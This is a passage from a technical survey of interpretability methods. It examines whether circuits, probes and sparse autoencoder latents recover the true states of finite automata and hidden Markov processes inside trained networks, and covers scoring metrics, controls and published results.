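Even with full access to a network, several incompatible explanations may pass the usual tests. Méloux and colleagues used networks small enough to list the candidates. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is parity for strings of two symbols. They counted a circuit as valid if it gave all the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They found 85 valid circuits, and each had an average of 536 consistent interpretations as a chain of logic gates. They also wrote down two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that behaved like the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

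Increasing the network from two to five neurons per layer raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

These counts depend on what makes two explanations different. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations. Someone who only wants to know whether the network tracks parity could accept both. Méloux and colleagues consider this pragmatic view, that an explanation may be good enough if it lets people predict and control the network. They are less hopeful about choosing the smallest circuit, because one extra node is a poor reason to reject a different algorithm.

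Later work also makes it unlikely that non-unique circuits are limited to toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports them in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, although the different circuits it finds do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with little overlap. The proof assumes that the components' contributions add up linearly and that the correct answer outscores the others by a clear margin. With enough components, many different subsets then add up to almost the same total, and the differences are smaller than the margin. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative groups of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high.

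The interchange intervention is a stricter test than matching outputs. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds a variable from one run into the other, and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Suppose an RNN computing parity has processed 11, and the researcher replaces its parity variable with the one from a run on 1. If the next symbol is 0, the network should output "odd". Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions that produce the predicted output. Since the variable may be spread over many neurons, researchers usually first re-encode the activations with an alignment map, a reversible function trained to make the interventions succeed.

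Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test becomes empty if the alignment map can be any reversible function. Every algorithm for a task then fits every network that solves it, under five premises:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings can.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no information is lost.
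- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The argument depends mainly on the second premise. If the activations still contain the whole input, a powerful enough map can compute any variable from it, whether or not the network does.

Sutter and colleagues also found the problem in experiments, where they tested language models on the earlier Mary and John task. With a flexible alignment map, even models with random weights, which can't do the task, reached perfect interchange-intervention accuracy. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model.

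The second premise can fail for finite automata. If an RNN has merged its hidden states for 1 and 111, no map, however powerful, can tell the two prefixes apart. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the fully merged parity networks that van Rossem and Saxe describe. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers almost always keep all the information about the input, at least before training and with unlimited numerical precision, so the theorem remains a concern for them.

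One of the two main replies to the theorem is that it only proves that a map exists, and such a map may simply memorise the inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not occurred in training, accuracy was low. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) develop this reply into a general view in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to an argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements almost any finite automaton if we may pair their states freely. Geiger and colleagues accept that even a contrived map gives a researcher control over the network, and are willing to call that implementation, but they hold that a good explanation must also predict what the network does on new inputs. This is easy to test with automata, because an experimenter can generate as many new strings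 as needed and knows the correct state after each.

The other reply is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. This helps, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can mislead too. Their theorem requires one direction in activation space that separates the inputs into groups by some feature, a wide enough gap between those groups, and another direction that changes the output when activations are pushed along it. A linear map can then link the two directions, so that swapping the feature appears to control the output even if the network never connects them. In one test, they made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

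A more worrying case involved a plausible variable, whether to carry a one in two-digit addition. Using a slightly extended linear map, the team found such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, and swapping it changed the answers as predicted. But when they deleted the two dimensions involved, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Addition evidently depends little on those dimensions, although networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part. Automaton states found by swapping should get the same deletion test.

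### Scores

Because no single test settles the matter, studies use several scores, which can disagree about the same tool.

**Probe accuracy over the majority baseline.** A probe that always names the most common state is right as often as that state occurs. If this share is m and the probe's accuracy is a, then

(a − m) / (1 − m)

is the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves. The correction matters most for automata with a garbage state, because that state can account for nearly all random strings.

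**F1 of the best latent.** This score asks whether some SAE latent is active in one state and nowhere else. Precision P is the share of the latent's active moments that fall in the state, and recall R is the share of the state's moments in which the latent is active. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Each state gets the score of its best latent, and the researcher averages these scores over the states. A latent that is always active has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the state's frequency p, so it scores 2p/(1 + p). If all states are equally common, the floor for the score is therefore 0.67 for parity and 0.5 for the modulo-3 counter, rather than zero.

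**One-to-one matching.** The best-latent score can match one latent to several states. A stricter score matches each state to a different latent, using the pairing with the highest total score. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every pairing. For parity, the always-active latent can then count for only one state, and the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The same algorithm can match clusters of activations to states. X fixes the clusters and the matching on one set of strings and computes the scores on another, to avoid fitting the matching to the test data.

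**Divergence of transition probabilities.** A tool may recover the states but get the moves between them wrong. X counts how often recovered state i is followed by recovered state j, turns the counts into probabilities T̂ᵢⱼ, and compares these with the true probabilities Tᵢⱼ:

(1/K) Σᵢ Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ ln(Tᵢⱼ / T̂ᵢⱼ),

where K is the number of states. The result is zero if the two tables agree, and a small constant added to the counts keeps it finite.

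X introduced this score for hidden Markov models, and it needs changing for automata. If each bit in the strings is a fair coin flip, parity is equally likely to change or stay the same, so all four true transition probabilities are 1/2. Labels assigned at random would give the same table and a perfect score. Using a separate table for each input symbol avoids this problem. After a 1, the true probability of moving from even to odd is 1, but random labels give 1/2, so the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

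**Swaps within and between states.** X also replaces an activation in one run with one from another string and measures how much the output probabilities change. If the recovered states matter to the network, swapping in an activation from the same state should change the probabilities little, and swapping in one from a different state should change them more. The score is the difference between the two effects. One advantage of using real activations instead of a cluster's average is that the network may never produce an activation like the average.

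In an RNN, the whole hidden state can be swapped, and the automaton then predicts every later answer exactly. In a transformer, later positions can still attend to the original symbols, so a swap at one position may not change later answers even if the activation contains the state.

### Controls

A high score may come from the input or the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. The most direct control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network with the same architecture but random weights. Random weights still mix the symbols in ways a probe can exploit. For example, a transformer that attends roughly equally to all positions already computes something close to the share of 1s. In X's easiest setting, the untrained transformer revealed the transitions almost as well as the trained one.

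As another control, the researcher can give the probe or clustering method the last few input symbols instead of the activations. If it recovers the states equally well, the method may only be reading recent input. Permutation automata are useful for this control because a window of recent symbols can't reveal their state. An automaton that only remembers its last symbol would be a poor test, since that symbol is enough to identify its state.

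To measure what a method scores by chance, the researcher scores it against shuffled labels. Shuffling moves the labels to different moments but preserves how common each state is. This control is especially important for large dictionaries, because with thousands of latents and few strings, some latent will match almost any labelling fairly well, and the best-latent score counts only the best match.

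### Six residues on a circle

Suppose a network counts modulo 6 and places its six states evenly around a circle of radius 1, with residue 0 at 0°, residue 1 at 60°, and so on. A dictionary of only three unit vectors, at 0°, 120° and 240°, can rebuild all six points exactly. Residues 0, 2 and 4 each need one vector. Residues 1, 3 and 5 are each the sum of the two nearest vectors, because two unit vectors 120° apart add up to a unit vector halfway between them.

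| Residue | Angle | Element at 0° | Element at 120° | Element at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 60° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 120° | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 180° | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 240° | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 300° | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The six rows are all different, and a linear probe on these codes identifies every residue. Yet each element is active in three states. If the states are equally common, its precision for any one of them is 1/3 and its recall is 1, so

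F1 = 2 · (1/3) · 1 / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5.

No element scores higher for any residue, and the average best F1 is 0.5. One-to-one matching gives 0.25, because three elements can cover only three of the six states.

Reconstruction error would not reveal the problem, because it is zero on all six points. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) shows how to prove an upper limit on an SAE's error over a whole region of activations, but a low error would not rule out this dictionary. The simple SAE encoder described earlier can't produce these exact strengths, but it can produce the same pattern of active elements, with residues 1, 3 and 5 rebuilt at two thirds of their proper length. The sparsity penalty would favour a dictionary with one element per residue, because its strengths add up to 1 on average instead of 1.5, but only if the dictionary has room for six elements.

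A dictionary that describes the network correctly can also get a low F1. For example, a network could count modulo 6 by running a parity counter and a modulo-3 counter side by side, as in a Krohn–Rhodes cascade. The natural dictionary would then have two latents for parity and three for the remainder modulo 3.

| Dictionary | Probe accuracy | Best F1 | One-to-one F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per residue | 100% | 1 | 1 |
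| Three elements on the circle | 100% | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Parity and remainder modulo 3 | 100% | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| One latent that is always active | 17% | 0.29 | 0.05 |

The parity and modulo-3 latents would match the network's own variables perfectly, but they score only 0.67 against the six-state automaton. A researcher can avoid this mistake by also scoring the latents against the states of the smaller counters, and can then use swaps to test whether the network uses those counters. If it does, replacing the parity variable alone should turn residue 1 into residue 4, which has the other parity but the same remainder modulo 3.

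## Probes tested against known states

Probes are easier to score than dictionaries of latents because the researcher chooses the variable in advance and only has to measure how well the activations predict it. A finite automaton gives the correct label after every symbol of every string. The main studies of this kind all used the process that generated the training data as their reference, rather than an automaton extracted from the network, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

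### Fewer states than the minimal automaton, or more

In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) asked whether a simple function can map an RNN's hidden states to the states of the minimal automaton. They generated about 500 random regular languages, with minimal automata of up to 14 states, and trained an RNN on each. A typical training set had 1,000 strings, half of them accepted. They then fitted decoders to predict the automaton's state from the hidden state after each symbol.

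Linear decoders did as well as nonlinear ones, but none did very well, and accuracy fell as the automata grew. Michalenko and colleagues suspected that the networks had merged some of the states, so they tried merging the labels. Their program tested every pair of states, merged the pair that gave the decoder the highest accuracy, and repeated this until only two groups remained. Any merge makes decoding easier, so they compared the result with random merges. The chosen merges raised accuracy faster, and a few were usually enough to reach 90%. The transitions between the merged states also matched the network's transitions well.

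This is puzzling, because an RNN that answers correctly on all strings can't merge two states of the minimal automaton. One of the paper's examples suggests an explanation. The language consists of an optional block of three or more digits from 4 to 6, then a 3, then at least one more digit from 4 to 6. The RNN merged the two states in which the automaton can read any number of 4s, 5s and 6s, a rejecting state before the 3 and an accepting state after it.

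Michalenko and colleagues made their rejected strings by swapping or shuffling the symbols of accepted ones, so every string in the data contains exactly one 3. A prefix without a 3 always gets one later, while a prefix with a 3 never gets another. The two states therefore never share a continuation in the data, and training gave the network no reason to separate them. The merged automaton may describe exactly what the network learned, and the target may be the wrong standard for judging the network's states. Querying the network on strings such as 444 and 3434, which the target rejects, would help settle this.

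Other RNNs have more distinct hidden states than the automaton has states. *Automata in Space* (Llarena, 2024, unpublished) compared six kinds of network on three languages: parity, OR (at least one 1) and AND (no 0s). The reference was a weighted automaton built by spectral learning. Llarena filled the Hankel matrix with the correct answers for the task, not with the networks' outputs, so the reference is the target automaton in weighted form rather than an automaton extracted from the networks.

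Llarena trained the networks on all strings of up to 12 symbols, until they made no errors on samples of strings with up to 24 symbols. Llarena then plotted the hidden states for short inputs such as 0101, joined each to the next, and compared the drawing with the automaton's diagram by eye. The RNNs often visited more points than the automaton has states, but all the points had the right output, so Llarena counted points with the same output as one state.

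For these three languages, that step can't fail if the network answers correctly. Each minimal automaton has one accepting and one rejecting state, so sorting the hidden states by output recovers both. The modulo-3 counter would be a real test because it rejects at both remainder 1 and remainder 2, and output alone can't separate those two states. Llarena acknowledges that having the same output is a weaker condition than the usual equivalence of states.

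Some networks do not compute a running state, so Llarena reconstructed one by recomputing the step that combines the symbols as a running total. The totals generally track the number of 1s (or of 0s, for AND), and the outputs computed from them move between two points, as the automaton does. In the transformers trained on OR and AND, this worked only after Llarena rescaled two parts of the network by factors found through trial and error. For parity, Llarena built the MLP and the transformer by hand because training had failed.

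One check in the study is more exact. Llarena also trained a weighted automaton on parity by gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks. Its matrix for the symbol 1 looks nothing like the textbook matrix that swaps two weights:

A₁ = [1.011, 0.061; −0.355, −1.011].

Multiplying the matrix for input 1 by itself gives almost exactly the identity matrix, so two 1s cancel out, as they should in parity. A check like this doesn't depend on which coordinates the network learned in training.

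### Agents that never learned the automaton

The networks in these studies had learned their tasks, at least on strings like those in training. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) studied networks that might not have learned theirs. These were agents trained by reinforcement learning, which choose actions and learn only from the rewards that follow.

In Allchin's task, a string grows one symbol at a time. At each step, the agent chooses the next symbol with probability c = 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws it at random. Each symbol updates the state of a hidden automaton. The agent sees all the symbols but never the state, and it gets a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state. The symbols determine the state, so the agent could work it out.

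Since the automaton is known, Allchin could compute the best possible result exactly. Let V(q, r) be the probability of success from state q with r symbols to go, if the agent plays perfectly. V(q, 0) is 1 for an accepting state and 0 for any other, and the earlier values follow from

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · meanₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1),

where δ is the automaton's transition function and a runs over the symbols. In parity, an agent that controls the last symbol can always win, and otherwise it wins half the time, so V is 0.75. Extra steps before the last one change nothing. Random play wins 50% of the time, which is 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin reports all rewards as a share of the optimum in this way.

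Allchin also checked whether the networks could represent the state by training them with the correct state as the label. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of RNN that learns how much of its hidden state to overwrite at each step, reached an accuracy of 1.00, even on strings four times as long as those in training. So if a GRU agent fails the probe, the cause is its training and not a lack of capacity. A plain transformer reached only 0.54 on long parity strings, which is about chance.

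The table shows GRU agents trained with two reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and the stronger PPO. "Full credit" means every action gets the final reward, and "discounted" means earlier actions get less. The probe columns give the accuracy of a linear probe minus the share of the most common state. "Modulo 3" means the remainder when the binary number read so far is divided by 3, not a count of the 1s.

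| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe | Modulo 3: reward | Modulo 3: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, discounted | 0.65 | +0.02 | 0.66 | +0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |
| PPO, discounted | 0.80 | +0.20 | 0.80 | +0.21 |
| Correct state as label | – | about +0.46 | – | about +0.60 |

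With A2C and full credit, the agents did no better than random play, and the probe was at chance. Five times as much training raised the reward on modulo 3 to 0.95 and the probe's score to +0.34, but neither changed on parity. Allchin then also rewarded the agent for each move that improved its chances under perfect play, which raised the probe's score on parity to +0.30. The network and the automaton were the same in all these runs, but whether the probe could find the state depended on the training.

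A larger experiment used 153 random automata with three to seven states. GRUs could learn all of these automata when given the correct states as labels. Allchin trained five PPO agents on each automaton and counted it as a failure if the probe achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over the majority baseline.

| Automata | Probe failed | State readable, reward low | State readable, reward high |
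|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation automata | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 others | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The result doesn't depend much on the details of the probe. With a nonlinear probe, 103 of the 106 failures remained. With thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.5, the failure rate for permutation automata stayed between 75% and 87%.

Some of the automata weren't minimal, so the probe might have scored lower for missing distinctions that don't affect play. But when Allchin merged all states that call for the same play, no classification changed.

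Most of the failing agents also earned little reward, with a median of 0.48 of the optimum, and agents reached 0.85 on only 2 of the 106 automata. The typical failing agent therefore hadn't learned the task, and the probe was correct not to find the state. Researchers can use a known task automaton to work out what a successful network has to track, but not whether a particular network tracks it.

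Allchin suggests that permutation automata are difficult because the reward carries almost no information about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later makes "even" and "odd" equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices don't depend on the symbols in between, an early action affects the expected reward only if the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps to go, the probability that it does is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Allchin offers this explanation only as a possible mechanism, because an agent that reacts to later symbols can avoid this problem. The mechanism also largely doesn't explain the 20 failures among the other automata.

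In a small follow-up, Allchin gave the language model Qwen2.5-3B the task in words, using remainders modulo 7 and strings of eight symbols. A probe read the state with an accuracy of 0.87 (chance is about 0.14) before the model had any training on the task. In one trained version, the probe still reached 0.78, although the reward had fallen to 0.06 of the optimum, below random play. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network learned the state from that training. It has to be compared with the network's score before training, a control that also mattered in X's experiments with hidden Markov models.

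### A hidden process in ordinary text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid a known process in generated English text, which is closer to natural language than strings of 0s and 1s. The process had eight states arranged in a ring. At each token (a word or part of a word), it stayed in its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. The language model Gemma-2-2B wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations at each token along one of eight unrelated SAE directions, chosen according to the current state. A smaller transformer, the student, then learned to predict the text from 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each, without access to the states.

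This is a hidden Markov model, so a probe should look for the belief state. Jerpelea could compute it by using Bayes' rule to combine the ring's transition probabilities with the probability Gemma gives each token under each of the eight pushes. An ideal observer that makes this calculation has far more information than the student, but it still identifies the current state correctly only 76.2% of the time.

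Jerpelea fitted a linear probe from the student's activations to the eight probabilities, and did the same for two control students. One had learned from text in which the process could jump to any of the other seven states, and the other from text written without pushes. The table gives results on the ring text. R² is the share of the variation in those probabilities that the probe explains.

| Student's training text | R² at the best layer | Correct state |
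|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Jumps to any state | 0.41 | 52% |
| No pushes | Low | Above chance |

The student trained without the ring reached 84% of the ring student's R². Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the eight kinds of text, not from having learned how the process moves between them. Jerpelea attributes the remaining difference of 0.08 to what the ring student learned about the ring. To check this, Jerpelea tested both students on the part of each document before the first change of state, where having learned the ring doesn't help, and they scored the same.

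Jerpelea also averaged the student's activations for each state and found that the eight averages lay in ring order. This could be an artefact, because activations just after a change of state may still carry traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. That alone would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first change, the circle disappeared from the two main directions of variation. Jerpelea then searched for any plane in which the averages follow a circle and found one that explains 38% of their variance. The true order of the states fitted better than all 2,519 other possible orders, but this was not true of either control student.

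The effect is probably real but modest. Eight averages vary in at most seven dimensions and the plane covers two of them, so the same fit explains 2/7 (29%) of the variance on average across all possible orders. Jerpelea did no interventions, so the study doesn't show whether the student uses the beliefs or the ring to predict text.

### Whether the network uses what a probe reads

A successful probe shows that a decoder of that kind can read the information from that part of the network on those inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected something that only correlates with the variable, and that later layers may never use what the probe reads.

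To test whether an agent uses the state that the probe reads, Allchin shifted the agent's activations along the direction that the probe associates with a different state. If it does, its preferred action should change to the one that suits the new state. In seven agents that had also been trained to predict the true state, this happened in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random shifts of the same size. Results were mixed for agents trained only on reward. In a task where the string has to end in 101, the probe read the state well, but the shifts succeeded in only 4% to 47% of cases across five runs, and in two of those runs they worked no better than random shifts.

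Those two agents may ignore the state, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* that the second possibility is serious. They studied a transformer trained on a hidden Markov model with three states, where the correct output for every belief is known. They fitted an ordinary linear probe and a ridge probe, which penalises large weights. They used each probe to shift the activations towards a chosen belief and compared the network's output with the correct output for that belief.

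| Probe | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00009 | 0.21 |
| Ridge | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The ordinary probe read the belief about 40 times more accurately, but its error after the shift was about 100 times larger. The reason lies in how the probes assign weights. If the activations are split into uncorrelated directions, the weight on each direction is

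w = cov / (var + λ/n),

where cov is the direction's covariance with the belief, var is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. For the ordinary probe, λ is zero. Suppose one direction has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, and another has variance 0.000001 and covariance 0.00001. The ordinary probe gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so a direction in which the activations hardly vary dominates. With λ/n = 0.01, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.001.

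Emneby and colleagues chose λ based on the results of the shifts. Choosing it by reading accuracy would have favoured the ordinary probe, which was worse at identifying what the network uses. So when a shift fails, as in two of Allchin's runs, the probe may be the cause.

Deleting a direction is another way to test whether the network needs it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) tried this in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, using small transformers trained on nested brackets with limited depth. A finite automaton can recognise these bracket sequences, but with 20 kinds of bracket and ten levels of nesting it needs more than ten trillion states, one for each possible sequence of open brackets. Researchers therefore probe for summaries of the state, such as the current depth.

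In harder versions of the task, the probe's estimates of depth had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth, yet deleting the depth directions did not reduce the network's accuracy. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. The partner matters because the network has to close the right kind of bracket, and the depth doesn't determine which kind that is. But Sharma and colleagues also found signs that the attention module uses the depth and distance directions to find the partner. The network may therefore use these directions when they are present, even though the deletion test shows that it can do without them.

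Probes can also lead researchers to overlook activations that affect a network's answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image-processing transformers trained to count objects. At some positions in the middle layers, probes found little information about the count, yet replacing the activations there changed the network's answer. The same could happen in a transformer that simulates an automaton by combining symbols in pairs, because its middle layers affect the answer without holding the current state.

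## Sparse dictionaries tested against known states

The most direct test of an SAE in this setting would be to train a network on a regular language, extract its automaton, and score the SAE's latents against the automaton's states. Nobody appears to have published such a test. Researchers have instead compared SAEs with the process that generated the training data, or with categories taken from its grammar. A low score in these tests could mean that the SAE missed a state the network stores, or that the network does not store that state as a separate direction.

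### Four hidden states and one small dictionary

X's benchmark is the closest match. Its two-layer transformers are trained on sequences from four-state HMMs at three levels of difficulty. The first hidden state emits its most likely symbol 78% of the time in the easy version and only 24% of the time in the hard version. X trained 15 networks, five at each level, and stopped training each one once its predictions were nearly as good as an ideal observer's.

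X then ran each network on 800 new strings and recorded the residual stream after the second layer. It sorted the activations into four clusters with k-means and matched each cluster to a hidden state. For comparison, X trained an SAE with 128 latents on the same activations. X doesn't explain how it turned the latents into four states, though clustering the latent strengths would be the obvious way. The table gives the divergence between the recovered and true transition probabilities on strings not used for fitting, where zero is a perfect match.

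| Source of the states | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of raw activations | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| SAE | 0.117 | 0.258 | 0.416 |
| Clusters in an untrained network | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |
| Clusters with shuffled labels | 0.379 | 0.355 | 0.367 |
| Random states | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.359 |

The SAE made almost no difference in the easy version, where even an untrained network did nearly as well as a trained one. In the medium version, the most informative of the three, training improved the clusters' score from 0.271 to 0.221 (lower is better), and the SAE lost about three quarters of that gain. In the hard version, clusters of raw activations did no better than random states, so there was little for the SAE to recover.

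X also tested whether the recovered states affect the network's output. It swapped activations within and between states. It also used state forcing, which replaces the activation at position 12 with the centre of a chosen cluster. It then compared the network's output with the symbol probabilities of the matching hidden state.

| Divergence in the output | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
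| Change after a swap within a state | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Change after a swap between states | 0.236 | 0.080 | 0.003 |
| Distance from target, no forcing | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.039 |
| Distance from target, right cluster | 0.323 | 0.188 | 0.0223 |
| Distance from target, wrong cluster | 0.938 | 0.394 | 0.0228 |

In the easy and medium versions, the clusters clearly affect the network's behavior, but in the hard version, forcing the wrong cluster works as well as forcing the right one. X repeated the analysis with a second set of transition probabilities, in which the hidden state tends to advance around a ring, and again found that recovery worsened from easy to hard.

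These interventions used the k-means clusters, so they don't show whether the SAE's latents have any causal effect. The evidence against the SAE is also weak. X tried only one SAE configuration and trained it for two passes over 480 strings of 40 symbols, or about 19,000 activations. A larger dictionary or longer training might have done better. X also made the task easier for k-means by giving k-means the number of states and using the true labels to match clusters to states.

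Even in the easy version, an ideal observer's best guess of the hidden state is right only 55.7% of the time, so transitions between best guesses may not follow the same probabilities as transitions between true states. A perfect tool applied to a perfect predictor could therefore still get a divergence above zero when compared with the answer key.

### What a good predictor stores instead

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from what an ideal observer has to know. If η is the observer's belief, written as a row of probabilities, then the belief after the next symbol x is

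η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1).

Each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x while moving from one hidden state to another. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to one.

Shai and colleagues' main example, the Mess3 process, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief about the current hidden state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal.

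A linear map with that many inputs might produce a clear picture from almost any data, so they ran several controls. Fitting the map on 20% of the data and testing it on the rest gave a similar error. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the picture collapsed to a point. The error also fell during training, which suggests that the network learned at least the finer detail. That last control matters because X found that the beliefs in the four-state HMMs could be recovered about as well from an untrained transformer, or from the last four symbols alone, as from a trained transformer.

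If a network stores beliefs in this way, an SAE with one latent for each hidden state would correctly describe the process but not the network, because the network has a continuum of internal states and the three hidden states are only the corners of that continuum. X draws a similar conclusion from the hard version of the benchmark, where the results fit a smooth representation without four separate regions.

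Some HMMs have a discrete set of known states to test against. Shai and colleagues also used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the string starts can hold only 36 different beliefs. The current belief and the next symbol determine the next belief, so the 36 beliefs and their updates form a finite automaton.

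Shai and colleagues found the 36 beliefs in the transformer trained on this process only when they joined the activations of all layers, not in the final layer alone. Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol, so the network can drop the distinctions between them before its last step. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95), and distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). An SAE trained only on the final layer would have missed some of these states because that layer no longer contained the information.

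The correct structure to test a dictionary against can change even within a layer. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3. They found the expected fractal after the MLP but a different one after attention.

Their explanation is that attention can't update a belief one symbol at a time. It can only add up a separate contribution from each earlier position. The best it can do in that form is

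r = π + Σₛ (πT^{|zₛ} T^{d−s} − π).

Here π is the belief before any symbols, T^{|zₛ} updates it on the symbol at position s, and T^{d−s} carries the result forward to the current position d. Each term is the correction from one symbol considered alone. The formula predicts that a symbol's weight is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step into the past, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other hidden states. At x = 0.15, a symbol three places further back has about a sixth of the weight. The trained network's attention followed this pattern closely, and the MLP then turned the sum into an approximation of the true belief.

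The activations between attention and the MLP have a structure that matches neither the hidden states nor the beliefs. If an SAE trained on them learns latents that also match neither, the mismatch would not show a fault in the SAE.

A process made of independent parts raises another difficulty. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) contrasts a joint representation, which covers every combination of the parts' states, with a factored one, which gives each part its own subspace. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) counts the dimensions for parts with |Qₙ| states each:

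joint: ∏ₙ|Qₙ| − 1; factored: Σₙ(|Qₙ| − 1).

For three copies of Mess3, a joint representation needs 26 dimensions and a factored one needs 6. The paper hypothesises that networks converge on a representation that needs no more dimensions than the factored one, and reports that factored representations influence the network's output. In such a network, one latent for each of the 27 joint states would be the wrong target for a dictionary, just as six latents are wrong for a modulo-6 counter built from parity and a modulo-3 counter.

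### Single latents and groups of latents

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent something continuous that a network stores. In "capture", a small fixed group of latents is active everywhere on a curved structure, and their strengths together give the position on it. In "tiling", each latent is active only in its own region. The three-element dictionary for six residues on a circle is close to capture, while a dictionary with one latent per residue is tiling.

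Neither is better in general. Tiling gives the dictionary that matches the automaton if a network has exactly six hidden states, but if the activations fill a triangle of beliefs, it suggests borders between states where the network has none.

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs with 512 latents on mixtures of known curved shapes. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents were active at a time. With fewer, the SAE split the shapes among unrelated groups of latents. With many more, redundant latents overlapped, which they call dilution. They point out that an SAE with low reconstruction error must still preserve the geometry, but it may be hard to find among the latents. To find it, they suggest looking for groups of latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

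Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such groups in a network whose beliefs are known. The training data combined five independent processes: three versions of Mess3 and two processes from quantum theory whose hidden state is a point on a sphere. Each token encoded one symbol from each process, giving 432 possible tokens. Levinson trained a small transformer on these data and SAEs with 256 latents on its activations. Levinson then grouped the latents whose decoder directions lie in a common subspace and measured how well each group predicted the belief about each process.

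| Process | R² of its best group |
|---|---|
| Mess3, first version | 0.893 |
| Mess3, second version | 0.719 |
| Mess3, third version | 0.314 |
| Quantum, first version | 0.551 |
| Quantum, second version | 0.577 |

Each of the five processes had its own group, with a mean R² of 0.61. The grouping used no labels, but the figures come from the best of many settings, which included 13 limits on the number of active latents. A researcher without the known beliefs would not know which setting to trust, so 0.61 is probably optimistic for that case.

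In the best group, one latent was active near the top corner of the first Mess3 triangle and another near its base. Together they tiled the triangle, but neither represented a hidden state or a coordinate of the belief. The same two latents also tended to be active in particular regions of the other four processes. This dictionary would have had a low best-latent F1 score even though groups of its latents encoded much of the belief.

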